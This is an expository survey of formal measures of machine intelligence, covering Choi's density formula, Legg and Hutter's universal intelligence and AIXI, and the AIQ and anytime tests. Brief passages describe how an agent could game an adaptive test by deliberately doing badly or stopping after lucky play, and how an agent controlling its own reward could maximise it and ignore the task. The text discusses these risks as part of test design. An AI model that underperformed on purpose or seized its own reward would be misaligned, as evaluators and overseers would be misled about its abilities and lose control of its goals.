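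That agreement is about people and doesn't automatically extend to machines. A programmer could combine one algorithm for number sequences with another for shapes and a third for verbal analogies. Legg and Hutter expect that such a program might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. Wang explains that human tests avoid this problem because people start with similar innate abilities, so those who solve more problems have probably learned better, and the score indirectly measures learning. Machines have no such common starting point. Researchers would have to show separately that machines' scores on different tests correlate, and that this isn't just because developers trained their systems for all of those tests.

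A tester can also report a profile of separate abilities instead of a total, which removes the need to choose weights. David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests became the standard ones, wanted a profile of each person's performance in different areas in addition to the overall IQ. For the two machines from the first section, the tester would report that one scored 0.9 on word problems and 0.2 on mazes, while the other scored 0.5 on both, and let the reader decide which ability matters more. The drawback is that the report doesn't rank either machine as more intelligent.

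The tester still has to decide which abilities to list. Louis Thurstone proposed seven, while J. P. Guilford proposed 120 and later 150, and critics objected that nobody could measure distinctions as fine as Guilford's. To justify a separate entry for planning, for example, a tester should show that scores on different planning tests correlate more closely with one another than with scores on memory or vocabulary tests.

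Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, take this approach to another disputed word. OpenAI's definition of an agent stresses that the system completes tasks independently, and Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Rather than choose between them, Lassiter and Bent sort existing tests under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. (Legg and Hutter's definition also contains the word "agent", but they use it for anything that takes the test.)

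Finally, a score can be useful because of what it predicts. Alfred Binet's test of 1905, the first modern intelligence test, consisted of 30 short tasks such as naming parts of the body and counting coins. Its results predicted how well children would do at school, which made them useful whether or not they measured intelligence itself. A comparable test for machines would have to predict how well systems its makers hadn't seen would do on tasks outside the test. It should also predict this better than simple facts such as a system's size or release date.

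Someone has to choose what an intelligence score should predict. Legg and Hutter point out that this choice is hard with animals. If survival or number of offspring were the standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Predictive success is therefore most convincing when people already agree on the outcome, such as school results or completing a particular job.

### A quantitative definition from April 2026

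A recent proposal shows how difficult the first of these approaches can be. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the "intelligence density" of any physical system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

C(S) is the system's description length, the number of bits needed to specify its program and data. N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't shorten the description of the other. Choi expresses this condition in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Both quantities apply to a particular domain, such as arithmetic or chess.

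Multiplication illustrates the formula. A table of all products of two single-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is about 700. The base-2 logarithm of 100 is 6.6, so the density is about 0.01. A table for all pairs of numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. At the same 7 bits each, its density is about 0.0002, and larger tables have even lower densities. (Choi gives 0.00005 for the 10,000-entry table, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

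A long-multiplication program needs only about 800 bits, however long the numbers are. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the density is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.8 for 100-digit numbers and 8 for 1,000-digit numbers. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its density grows without limit, and has merely memorised it if the density shrinks towards zero.

Unlike a test of behaviour alone, a measure that includes description length can distinguish Block's machine, which stores a reply for every possible conversation, from a speaker who composes replies. Choi calculates that a table covering 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

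Choi expects the objection that his formula merely redefines intelligence. He replies that this assumes there is a "real" intelligence that the formula misses, although no definition is generally accepted. He writes that if intelligence is a natural kind, the formula measures it, and if not, the formula still measures a real physical quantity that is useful in explanations. He adds that the formula matches people's intuitive judgments of systems from rocks to brains.

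Choi is right that a definition can't be dismissed just because its author stipulated it. But a critic disputes precisely the claim that the formula would measure a natural kind, if there is one, and Choi doesn't argue for that claim separately. The fallback is too easy to satisfy, since a formula can measure something real without measuring intelligence. Choi's reply therefore depends on how well the definition matches intuitive judgments, and the definition has serious problems matching them.

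Choi puts the multiplication program in the same category as the human brain because both "know" their domains, but the program has a higher density. Choi estimates the brain's description length at about 10¹⁴ bits, which makes its density for multiplication about 125 billion times lower than the program's. He calls this "the cost of breadth". Breadth raises the brain's total, because the logarithms for unrelated domains add up, but the brain would need about 125 billion domains as rich as multiplication to match the program's density. Wang observes that most people don't consider an ordinary arithmetic program intelligent. Legg and Hutter's rat is also a counterexample, because the density formula ranks the smaller of two equally capable systems higher.

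The formula also does not account for correctness. A program that multiplies two numbers and then adds 1 would get every answer wrong, yet have almost the same density as one that gets them all right. Choi accepts this and describes such a system as "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer, not an unintelligent one". He also concedes that a source of pure randomness technically meets his criterion, and says that correctness shows whether a system's output is directed at a domain. But checking correctness requires somebody to supply the correct answers, although Choi presents it as an advantage that the measure requires no observer, external reward or specified environment.

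Choi leaves a systematic comparison with human judgments of intelligence to future work. His measure also excludes how a system acquires its rules. He treats that as part of "understanding", which he thinks Legg and Hutter's measure captures. But learning and adaptation are central to most of the expert definitions Legg and Hutter started from, so Choi's measure omits much of what those experts meant by intelligence.

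## Universal intelligence: average reward over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This doesn't specify how to score an agent in one environment, which environments to include or how much each should count. Their formula for universal intelligence defines all three without relying on anyone's judgment of which tasks matter.

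### Scoring an agent in one environment

If an agent's score is the total of the rewards it receives in every round, the ranking of agents can depend on when the tester stops. In the previous section, for example, the quick machine led in short games and the slow one led in long games.

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually deal with this by discounting, which means multiplying a reward by a factor γ for every round of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away counts as 0.42, and the agent gains little from planning more than about 20 rounds ahead. Some tasks need a longer view, whatever γ is, and the tester would have to choose γ. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then the expected total:

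V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

Here r₁ is the reward in round 1, and so on. An environment could give a reward of up to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. Each environment now sets its own balance between early and late reward. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that lucky early moves in simple environments may therefore count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones.

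### Which environments count, and how much

The formula includes every environment that a computer program can simulate, provided its total reward stays within the limit. A larger set would contain environments with no finite description, which no computer could run as a test. Environments can involve chance, because a short program can specify that a coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, even though no program can list the results of future tosses. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense, so the restriction should exclude little that a real machine could encounter.

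There are infinitely many computable environments, so equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter instead follow Occam's razor and give simpler environments more weight. If the shortest program for environment μ is K(μ) bits long, the environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)). A complexity of 3 bits gives a weight of 1/8, and 10 bits gives 1/1,024. Each extra bit halves the weight, just as it halves the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.

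The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the sum of its weighted values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all the admitted environments. On the reference machine, no valid program is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most 1, and Υ lies between 0 and 1. No person judges the agent, serves as its model, writes its tasks or supplies a score for comparison, but somebody has to choose the reference machine that determines K.

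### Complexity and difficulty

A complex environment can be easy, so giving complex environments so little weight is less odd than it may seem to the many people who think of intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The environment is very hard to predict, but an agent that does nothing still performs perfectly. Legg and Hutter consider a problem difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex.

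A simple environment can also be hard. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) discusses needle-in-a-haystack functions, which are 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. With a million positions, a program needs about 20 bits to encode the needle's position, plus a few fixed instructions. If every position is equally likely, any search takes about 500,000 tries on average.

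Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about its environment, not to its solutions. Preferring simple hypotheses improves an agent's average reward only if simple environments carry more weight, regardless of their difficulty.

Hibbard objects that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing answers, whereas the programs in the formula are questions. Longer programs tend to pose harder questions, so arguably they should count more. He concedes that the weights must eventually approach zero for infinitely many of them to have a finite sum. A finite number of environments therefore determines all but a tiny part of any agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection using a cut-off of 100 bits, though the real cut-off would depend on the reference machine. Almost all environments are more complex than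 the cut-off, yet they have hardly any effect on Υ, so a machine could make great progress on complex tasks while its universal intelligence barely changed.

### How the formula ranks simple agents

Legg and Hutter compare a series of agents to show that the formula gives sensible results. The weakest chooses its actions at random. It gets some reward in environments that give reward whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is high, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else.

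A simple learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average for the current observation 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. This lets it exploit some regularity in many environments.

The simple learner fails in an environment with two actions, up and down, where the reward in round k is 2^(−k) if the agent's latest action differs from the one before. The best strategy is to alternate, but the simple learner can't discover this because its table doesn't include its previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn to alternate.

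Both learners fail on the playground slide because they consider only the next reward. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. After climbing, it always slides down in the next round, and sliding in round k earns 2^(−k). Over two rounds starting with round k, resting twice earns about 0.09 × 2^(−k), while climbing and sliding earns 0.5 × 2^(−k), more than five times as much. The two learners rest except when a random action makes them climb, whereas a forward-looking agent, which maximises the sum of the next two rewards, climbs.

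Legg and Hutter conclude that Υ rises with each improvement. This order is plausible, but they haven't proved it. A table that covers two rounds has many more entries to fill, so the agent with the longer memory learns more slowly wherever only the latest observation matters. Delay can also lose much of the reward, since the alternating environment, for example, gives more than 99% of its possible reward within ten rounds. The longer memory raises Υ only if its gains outweigh such losses.

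Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, so they suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works as follows:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K).
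2. After each observation, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation.
3. For each action it could take, it calculates the expected future reward over all hypotheses and all possible continuations.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward and returns to step 2.

Suppose two hypotheses have complexities of 3 and 5 bits. The simpler one starts as the favourite by 4 to 1. If the next observations have a probability of 1/8 under the simpler hypothesis and 1 under the other, the more complex hypothesis becomes the favourite by 2 to 1.

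AIXI has the highest possible Υ because it maximises the weighted average that Υ measures. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter helped write, stresses that other agents may still beat AIXI in particular environments. It also warns against comparing AIXI with a trained language model, because AIXI is a learning method that starts without data. A fair comparison would be between AIXI and the method used to train the model, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

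Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because K is incomputable. Legg and Hutter leave it to the designers of practical tests to replace K with something computable.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that computable agents can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. They use a version of Υ with discounting, in which late rewards count for very little, so an agent could store AIXI's actions for enough early rounds and do anything afterwards. This agent would be a lookup table like Block's. The proof shows that a suitable table exists but does not give a way to compute it.

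### A ranking that depends on the reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist excels in environment C and does badly elsewhere, while a generalist does fairly well in A and B. Two reference machines assign different complexities:

| Environment | Specialist's value | Generalist's value | K on machine 1 | K on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 10 |
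| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 | 3 |

On machine 1, the weights of A, B and C are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. The specialist scores 0.1/8 + 0.1/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.017, and the generalist scores 0.6/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.2/1,024, or about 0.094. On machine 2, the weights of A and C are swapped. The specialist scores about 0.128 and the generalist about 0.044, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

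Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but this limit does little to keep the ranking stable. A difference of 7 bits in K, less than the usual storage for one typed character, multiplies or divides a weight by 2⁷, or 128. If every program grew by the same amount, all scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change when some programs become shorter relative to others. For example, if A and B kept their original complexities but C's program shrank from 10 bits to 3, the specialist would lead by 0.141 to 0.119.

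Hibbard proves that a tester can choose a single environment and make it determine almost the entire score. To favor chess, for example, he constructs a reference machine that runs the chess environment when it receives the one-bit program "1". Programs for an ordinary machine still work, but only with a long row of zeros in front. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and with ten zeros, all other environments together weigh at most 1/1,024. If Deep Blue's value at chess is 0.9 and the simple learner's is 0.1, Deep Blue scores at least 0.45 and the learner at most 0.051.

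Leike and Hutter show that AIXI suffers from the same problem. They choose any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing, and construct a machine that gives a large weight to a punishing environment. That environment acts normally as long as the agent does nothing, but pays zero forever after any other action. An AIXI with these weights keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than some tiny reward, ε, from doing so. Experience can't correct it, because the punishing environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent tries something else. Leike and Hutter derive three results:

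- An AIXI built with one reference machine can score almost the minimum on a measure that uses another.
- For any given AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores at most ε while the best agents score at least 1 − ε.
- Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, comes within ε of the highest score on some reference machine.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality", co-written by AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, concludes that AIXI is "a relative theory" because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. This dependence is much less serious for pure prediction, where changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. A predictor sees the next symbol even when its guess was wrong, whereas an agent that never tries an action may never learn what reward it would have brought.

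### Would a simple reference machine solve the problem?

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example by its number of internal states and symbols. They expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and found that the ranking of their example agents was fairly insensitive to natural choices of machine.

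This reply is partly persuasive, because Hibbard's machine has a one-bit command for chess, which no ordinary programming language has, and a proof that bad machines exist doesn't show that ordinary ones are bad. But a rule that excludes the bad machines has to define "simple" or "natural". Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translation programs between the new machine and an ordinary one, in both directions. This doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must first choose the ordinary machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find natural machines by letting machines simulate one another at random and looking for a stable long-run distribution, but no such distribution exists.

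Requiring translations between machines to be short wouldn't exclude every bad machine either. Running ordinary programs on the machine that rewards doing nothing takes only about 10 extra bits when ε is 0.001. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the favoured behaviour. A strict limit on length could therefore exclude a machine that favours grandmaster chess, but "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

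High intelligence does not guarantee a stable rank either. An agent that did at least as well as its rival in every environment, and better in some, would rank higher on every reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has this advantage over another. Whenever two agents would act differently in the same situation, some computable environment rewards one action forever and punishes the other. The claim that simple reference machines give sensible rankings is therefore a reasonable conjecture about ordinary languages and real agents, and testers can check it by comparing rankings under several languages. A large lead spread over many environments is more likely to hold across languages than a narrow one.

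*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that researchers agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. The proposal is about prediction, but a similar agreement for Υ would make scores comparable. It wouldn't show that the weights were right, and whoever chose the machine would still be deciding how much each task counts.

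### The No Free Lunch objection

Suppose an agent has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must predict the next one. If all 16 four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so predicting that the pattern will continue works no better than predicting that it will break. The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, extends this idea to search. When performance is averaged equally over all possible problems, no search method beats random search, provided that neither tries the same point twice. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

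Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their formula doesn't use. They are right, and Hibbard shows why the weights matter with a finite version of the measure. In his version, environments with the same number of internal states have equal weight and never return to an earlier state. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

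Unequal weights make it possible to rank agents, but they need a justification. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The success of science is good evidence that the world has patterns to learn, but much weaker evidence that an environment's weight should halve with every extra bit.

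Even with simplicity weights, the advantage over random search can be small. Everitt and colleagues prove that some methods beat others once the number of positions is large enough. But the expected number of tries to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of positions, because needle-in-a-haystack functions are simple enough to receive a noticeable share of the weight. They caution that the constant of proportionality may be tiny, so the result has little bearing on ordinary searches.

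Legg and Hutter wondered whether a more general No Free Lunch theorem might limit the Υ of computable agents. In the discounted version, the result about stored actions rules out any such limit below AIXI's score.

### Can a reward express every goal?

The formula also assumes that every goal can take the form of a reward. Legg and Hutter (2006) explain in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that building a goal into the agent would restrict it to that goal. A reward can depend on winning a game or solving a puzzle, so an agent that always aims to collect reward can be given many different goals.

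Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rewards don't come from the universe itself. When somebody touches a hot object, the pain comes from the person's own body. But an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum and ignore the task, much as people can use drugs to interfere with pleasure and pain. The most accurate model would therefore have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. For simplicity, Legg and Hutter make this system part of the environment.

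This arrangement explains where rewards come from, but some goals are still hard to express as rewards. Suppose a hospital wants to treat as many patients as possible while keeping the risk of running out of blood below 1%. An expected total can include a penalty for running out, but the penalty that keeps the risk just below 1% in one hospital may allow 3% in another. Because the goal concerns the probability itself, no fixed penalty expresses it in every environment. A goal with two aims that nobody is willing to trade against each other is also hard to reduce to one number. Υ measures success at goals that can be expressed as an expected total, a very large class that may not include everything people mean by a goal.

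### Repairs and later views

Hibbard proposes less abstract weights. He would write environments in an ordinary programming language, set a minimum and maximum program length, and use numbers for actions and observations. The minimum prevents a few tiny programs from dominating the score. Numbers allow similar actions to have similar results, as they often do in the physical world. These choices deliberately favour environments like ours, because Hibbard thinks a useful measure must do so.

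*Intelligence via ultrafilters* proposes rules for comparing agents without giving each one a number, and acknowledges that these rules are even harder to compute than Υ.

AIXI is also incomputable, so no computable environment can contain it or another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues addressed this limitation in 2025 with a theory of agents that are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves.

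Genewein and colleagues still use Υ as the theoretical basis for a continuous scale of machine intelligence, though they don't apply it literally. They now say the choice of reference machine may be more than "a theoretical nuisance" in practice. One possible remedy is to train a general predictor or agent on as much varied data as possible, so that its expectations come from the data instead of from an arbitrary reference machine. They also consider limiting the tasks to those that interest people now or will in the future, or giving such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and either change would require people to decide which tasks matter.

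## Turning the universal measure into tests that can be run

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, and Legg and Hutter left the design of a workable test for later. Within four years, two groups had worked on one. The first estimated the weighted sum from a random sample of environments. The second redesigned the measure so that a test could adapt to the test-taker and stop at any time.

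### Drawing environments at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, called their test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It works as follows:

1. Write a program by choosing bits at random until the program is complete.
2. Run the program as an environment. Discard it if it ever needs more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action.
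3. Let the agent interact with the environment for a fixed number of rounds, and record its reward.
4. Repeat with new programs, and average the results.

As a formula, the estimate for agent π from N sampled programs is

AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V(π, pᵢ)

where V(π, pᵢ) is the agent's reward in the environment that program pᵢ produces. The formula has no weights because the random drawing supplies them. A particular 3-bit program comes up once in 8 draws on average, and a particular 5-bit program once in 32. In 3,200 draws, the tester gets the shorter program about 400 times and the longer one about 100 times, so the shorter one counts four times as much in a plain average.

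Sampling programs spares the tester from working out each environment's complexity, which saves a lot of computing. Legg and Veness point out that for the C-test, an older test made of letter sequences, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running over 2 trillion programs. However, the tester knows the length of only one program for each environment, and a shorter one may exist. Sampling also changes the measure slightly, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, although the shortest adds the most.

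The time limit in step 2 removes programs that run forever and programs that take too long, since neither is useful in a test.

Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight one-character instructions, such as "add one to this cell" and "repeat". They added a ninth that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. About 90% of the programs stayed within the time limit.

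The rewards also had to change for AIQ, because a tester can't check whether an arbitrary program stays within universal intelligence's limit on total reward. Each round in AIQ gives a reward between −100 and 100, and all rounds count equally.

The first bit of each program determines whether the environment reverses the sign of its rewards. If a program gives a reward of 60 in every round, whatever the agent does, the same program with the other first bit gives −60, and the two cancel out. An agent that acts randomly or always repeats one action ignores its rewards, so it behaves the same way on average in both versions of any program. Its rewards in the two versions therefore cancel out, and its expected AIQ is zero. Only an agent that responds to its rewards can have an expected AIQ above zero.

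### The AIQ results of 2011

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Apart from the random one, they were:

- Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each combination of observation and action.
- Q(λ), which also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward.
- HLQ(λ), a version of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate.
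- MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness drew 10,000 programs per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needed too much computing. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked as expected, from lowest to highest: random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower. The order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, whose complex model seems to take a long time to learn. Attempts to make MC-AIXI score as well in short runs failed.

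They also varied the power of a single agent, MC-AIXI. In runs of 50,000 rounds, its score rose steadily as it simulated more futures before each action. Lengthening its memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of about 8, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Legg and Veness had tuned the learning agents for the best test scores, and the order they expected was itself an expert opinion. They accept that no experiment can show that an intelligence test is correct, and they describe their results as a single data point on the most worrying problem, the choice of reference machine. The results were much the same with 2, 10 or 20 symbols on the tape instead of 5, and with a longer time limit. These were small changes to one language, so they give little indication of how the agents would rank in a very different one.

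### A test that adapts and can stop at any time

Random drawing also keeps producing the simplest environments, a weakness Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had already described in *Measuring universal intelligence*. By their rough estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of up to 4 bits carry about 95% of the weight. The problem was milder in BF, where over 60% of the usable programs were longer than ten symbols. Even so, Legg and Veness found programs of under five symbols uninteresting. To get more precise estimates, their software concentrated on programs of 20 to 40 symbols and corrected the average for this.

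Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit only environments that meet two conditions. One is that the environment must be reward-sensitive, meaning that at every point the agent can still affect its rewards within a set number of rounds. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where every move loses. A tester could fix this by giving more points for losing later.

The environment must also be balanced, which means that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a random agent averages zero in the long run. In one of their examples, a robot sees three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty, and presses the button for one of them. The reward is 1 for the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time. The black ball is never in the first cell and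 is in each of the others half the time. Always pressing the first button therefore averages 0.5 a round, and always pressing either of the others averages −0.25. A robot that presses at random averages zero, while one that always chooses the white ball gets 1 every round.

With AIQ's reversed signs, a random agent may do well in one twin and badly in the other. In a balanced environment, a clearly positive average shows that the agent did better than chance in that environment. The anytime test uses this information to choose the next one:

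1. Start at complexity level ξ = 1 with a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment near that level which the agent hasn't seen, and let the agent act until the time is up.
3. Calculate the average reward, r. Change the level to ξ + ξr/2 and make the time limit 50% longer.
4. Return to step 2. Whenever somebody stops the test, the score is the average of r over all the environments so far.

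At level 8, an average reward of 0.5 moves the agent up to level 10, and an average of −0.5 moves it down to level 6. Complexity here is a version of Levin complexity, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure is computable.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also considered how an agent might cheat. It could do badly on purpose to get back to easy environments, but the level falls in proportion to the negative reward, and that reward counts towards the score. It could also act at random until it got lucky and then stop. To counter this, the scoring rule leaves out part of the record if the agent stops early. An agent that takes ten actions in the first quarter of the time and then does nothing is scored on only the first two.

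Starting the time limit at one microsecond makes the test suitable for very fast machines but puts people at a disadvantage. The limit reaches one second only after about 34 environments, which take about two seconds altogether. A person would score zero on nearly all of them. A 20-minute test has room for about 50 environments, so even perfect scores in the other 16 would give an average of only 0.32.

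A tester who knows roughly how fast the test taker is can start with a longer time limit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts rounds instead of seconds, and they recommend using both versions. An agent that does badly in the timed version and well in the other is intelligent but slow.

### People and Q-learning on the same tasks

The Spanish-funded anYnt project, which ran from September 2009 to December 2011, aimed to create a practical test for animals, people and machines, according to its website, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*. Its simplified prototype didn't adapt its difficulty or measure speed. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the prototype to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They also gave it to Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that they didn't consider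 very intelligent.

Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells each. The player and two other pieces, called Good and Evil, moved between connected cells. The player received a reward for sharing a cell with Good and a penalty for sharing one with Evil. Good and Evil each repeated a fixed sequence of moves, so a player who learned the sequence could predict where Good would go next. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together lasted 350.

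People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and nobody told them which symbol was Good. Q-learning received the same information as a string of characters. Its one advantage was that the researchers had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each.

Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and people earned 0.237. Random play would average zero. If Q-learning and people were equally good at the task, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction, but it showed no sign of the large human advantage the researchers expected.

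The researchers estimated the complexity of each task by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. The estimate therefore reflected something that made the tasks harder for both.

### Why people did no better

One explanation is that people spent much of the test working out the rules. In a questionnaire, most said they hadn't understood how the tasks worked until about halfway through, and some said they found the colours of the cells distracting (Insa Cabrera, 2011, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis on the same trial).

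But Q-learning was also far from its best. In a separate run in one eight-cell environment, it slowly approached an average of about 0.625 over 10,000 steps. A program that moved to Good's cell whenever that cell was within reach, and otherwise tried to avoid Evil, earned nearly 0.5. The trial with people thus seems to have compared them with Q-learning before either had learned much. A longer test might not have favoured people, because they found the longer sequences hard to memorise and Q-learning improves with practice.

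The tasks may also have lacked the features that let people use their intelligence. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, note that the exercises were independent, so what people learned in one didn't help them in the next. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and the player had nobody to cooperate or compete with. With so few pieces and cells, Q-learning could store the situations it met in a simple table. Legg and Veness suspected that the random movement patterns suited algorithms better than people.

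Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the main problem might be that the measure favours short programs. Such programs rarely produce social behaviour or tasks that build on one another, so a test that samples them may miss much of human intelligence. This is a reasonable criticism of universal intelligence, but the trial provides little evidence for it. The researchers set the numbers of cells themselves, then used simple random rules to connect the cells and generate the moves, instead of drawing programs from a general-purpose language. Legg and Veness considered this a significant departure from the measure.

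The score may also have been right for these tasks. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not rank very high on a universal measure. Insa Cabrera rejects the tie as a comparison of intelligence because he assumes, without testing it, that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning. Few would disagree with him, but he is judging the test by human opinion, even though no human judge scored the answers.

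### Work since 2011

The project's researchers next tried to add social behaviour. anYnt lists experiments on competition and cooperation, and a proposal meant to produce more realistic environments, the Darwin-Wallace distribution. Insa Cabrera explains that evolving social agents from scratch would take far too long, so a tester could fill the environments with the algorithms under test. In his trial, Q-learning did worse in shared environments than alone. The other agents' positions multiplied the number of situations in its table, and it learned nothing useful from their behaviour.

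In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) proposed weighting each task by its difficulty, which depends on the complexity of an acceptable solution, and moved away from both random sampling and adaptive testing.

Other researchers later repeated and extended the AIQ tests. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the 2011 experiments and got similar results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents but different values for MC-AIXI, so the top of the original ranking is less certain than the rest. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, a 2023 workshop paper, Ondřej Vadinský and Petr Zeman applied AIQ to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from rewards. Their code, *AIQ POA*, adds two such agents, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimization.

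These AIQ studies scored reinforcement learning agents, not language models. A language model could take the test if a harness gave it each observation and reward as text, but running 10,000 programs for 100,000 rounds each would require a billion decisions. At one second per decision, a single copy of the model would need almost 32 years, so a tester would have to run many copies at once or use a much shorter test.

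## Setting difficulty by program length instead of human scores

Legg and Hutter warned that a narrow program could earn a respectable IQ, and such a program already existed. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that came out of an undergraduate project and took a quarter of a semester.

The program recognised the type of a question from keywords. It then checked number sequences for a few common patterns, such as a constant difference or ratio, and searched a word list to solve word puzzles. Over twelve IQ tests it averaged 96, close to the human average of 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and were high on tests with plenty of number patterns and low on tests of language and general knowledge. A person retyped most of the questions in a format the program could read. For question types it couldn't attempt,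 such as pictures, the researchers gave it the score expected from guessing.

A person with an IQ of 96 can usually hold a conversation and learn a new job, but this program could do neither. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues note that the narrow abilities an IQ test measures may not indicate broad ability in non-humans.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to give their systems IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a panel could always pick questions that current machines fail. But the panel would have to keep replacing those questions as machines improved, just as websites keep changing the distorted letters they use to block bots.

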